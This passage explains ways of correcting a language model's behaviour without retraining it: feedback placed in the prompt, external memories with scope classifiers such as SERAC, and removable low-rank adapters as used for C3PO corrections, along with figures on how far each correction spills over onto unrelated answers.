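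Keeping a correction in the prompt avoids any permanent change to the model, but the correction can still affect answers outside its scope. Stephan and colleagues put feedback in the prompt and told the model to apply it only where it was relevant, but the model's answers to other prompts still changed by 0.50 on their scale. When they had the model reason first about whether the feedback applied, that change fell to 0.25, but the model's score for following the feedback where it was relevant also fell, from 0.68 to 0.40.

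The prompts that Hunter and colleagues used to strengthen character traits also had side effects. But a developer can remove a prompt, and on the RippleEdits benchmark, prompting did better than weight editing on questions whose answers follow from the correction.

An external memory such as SERAC or INLAY uses a scope classifier to decide whether a correction applies to a question. When the classifier selects no correction, the answer stays exactly the same, which no method of training the weights can guarantee. But the developer still has to show the classifier which questions a correction covers, and a classifier that detects questions about the Earth's mass might miss the question of whether the Earth would float.

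A developer can compromise between training the model and leaving it alone by putting each correction in a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter undoes the correction. Stephan and colleagues trained each C3PO correction this way. They also trained adapters for two pieces of feedback separately and added them together. Over ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces about as well as the separate models had, and its other answers changed no more than theirs had. Whether hundreds of adapters would combine as well is an open question.
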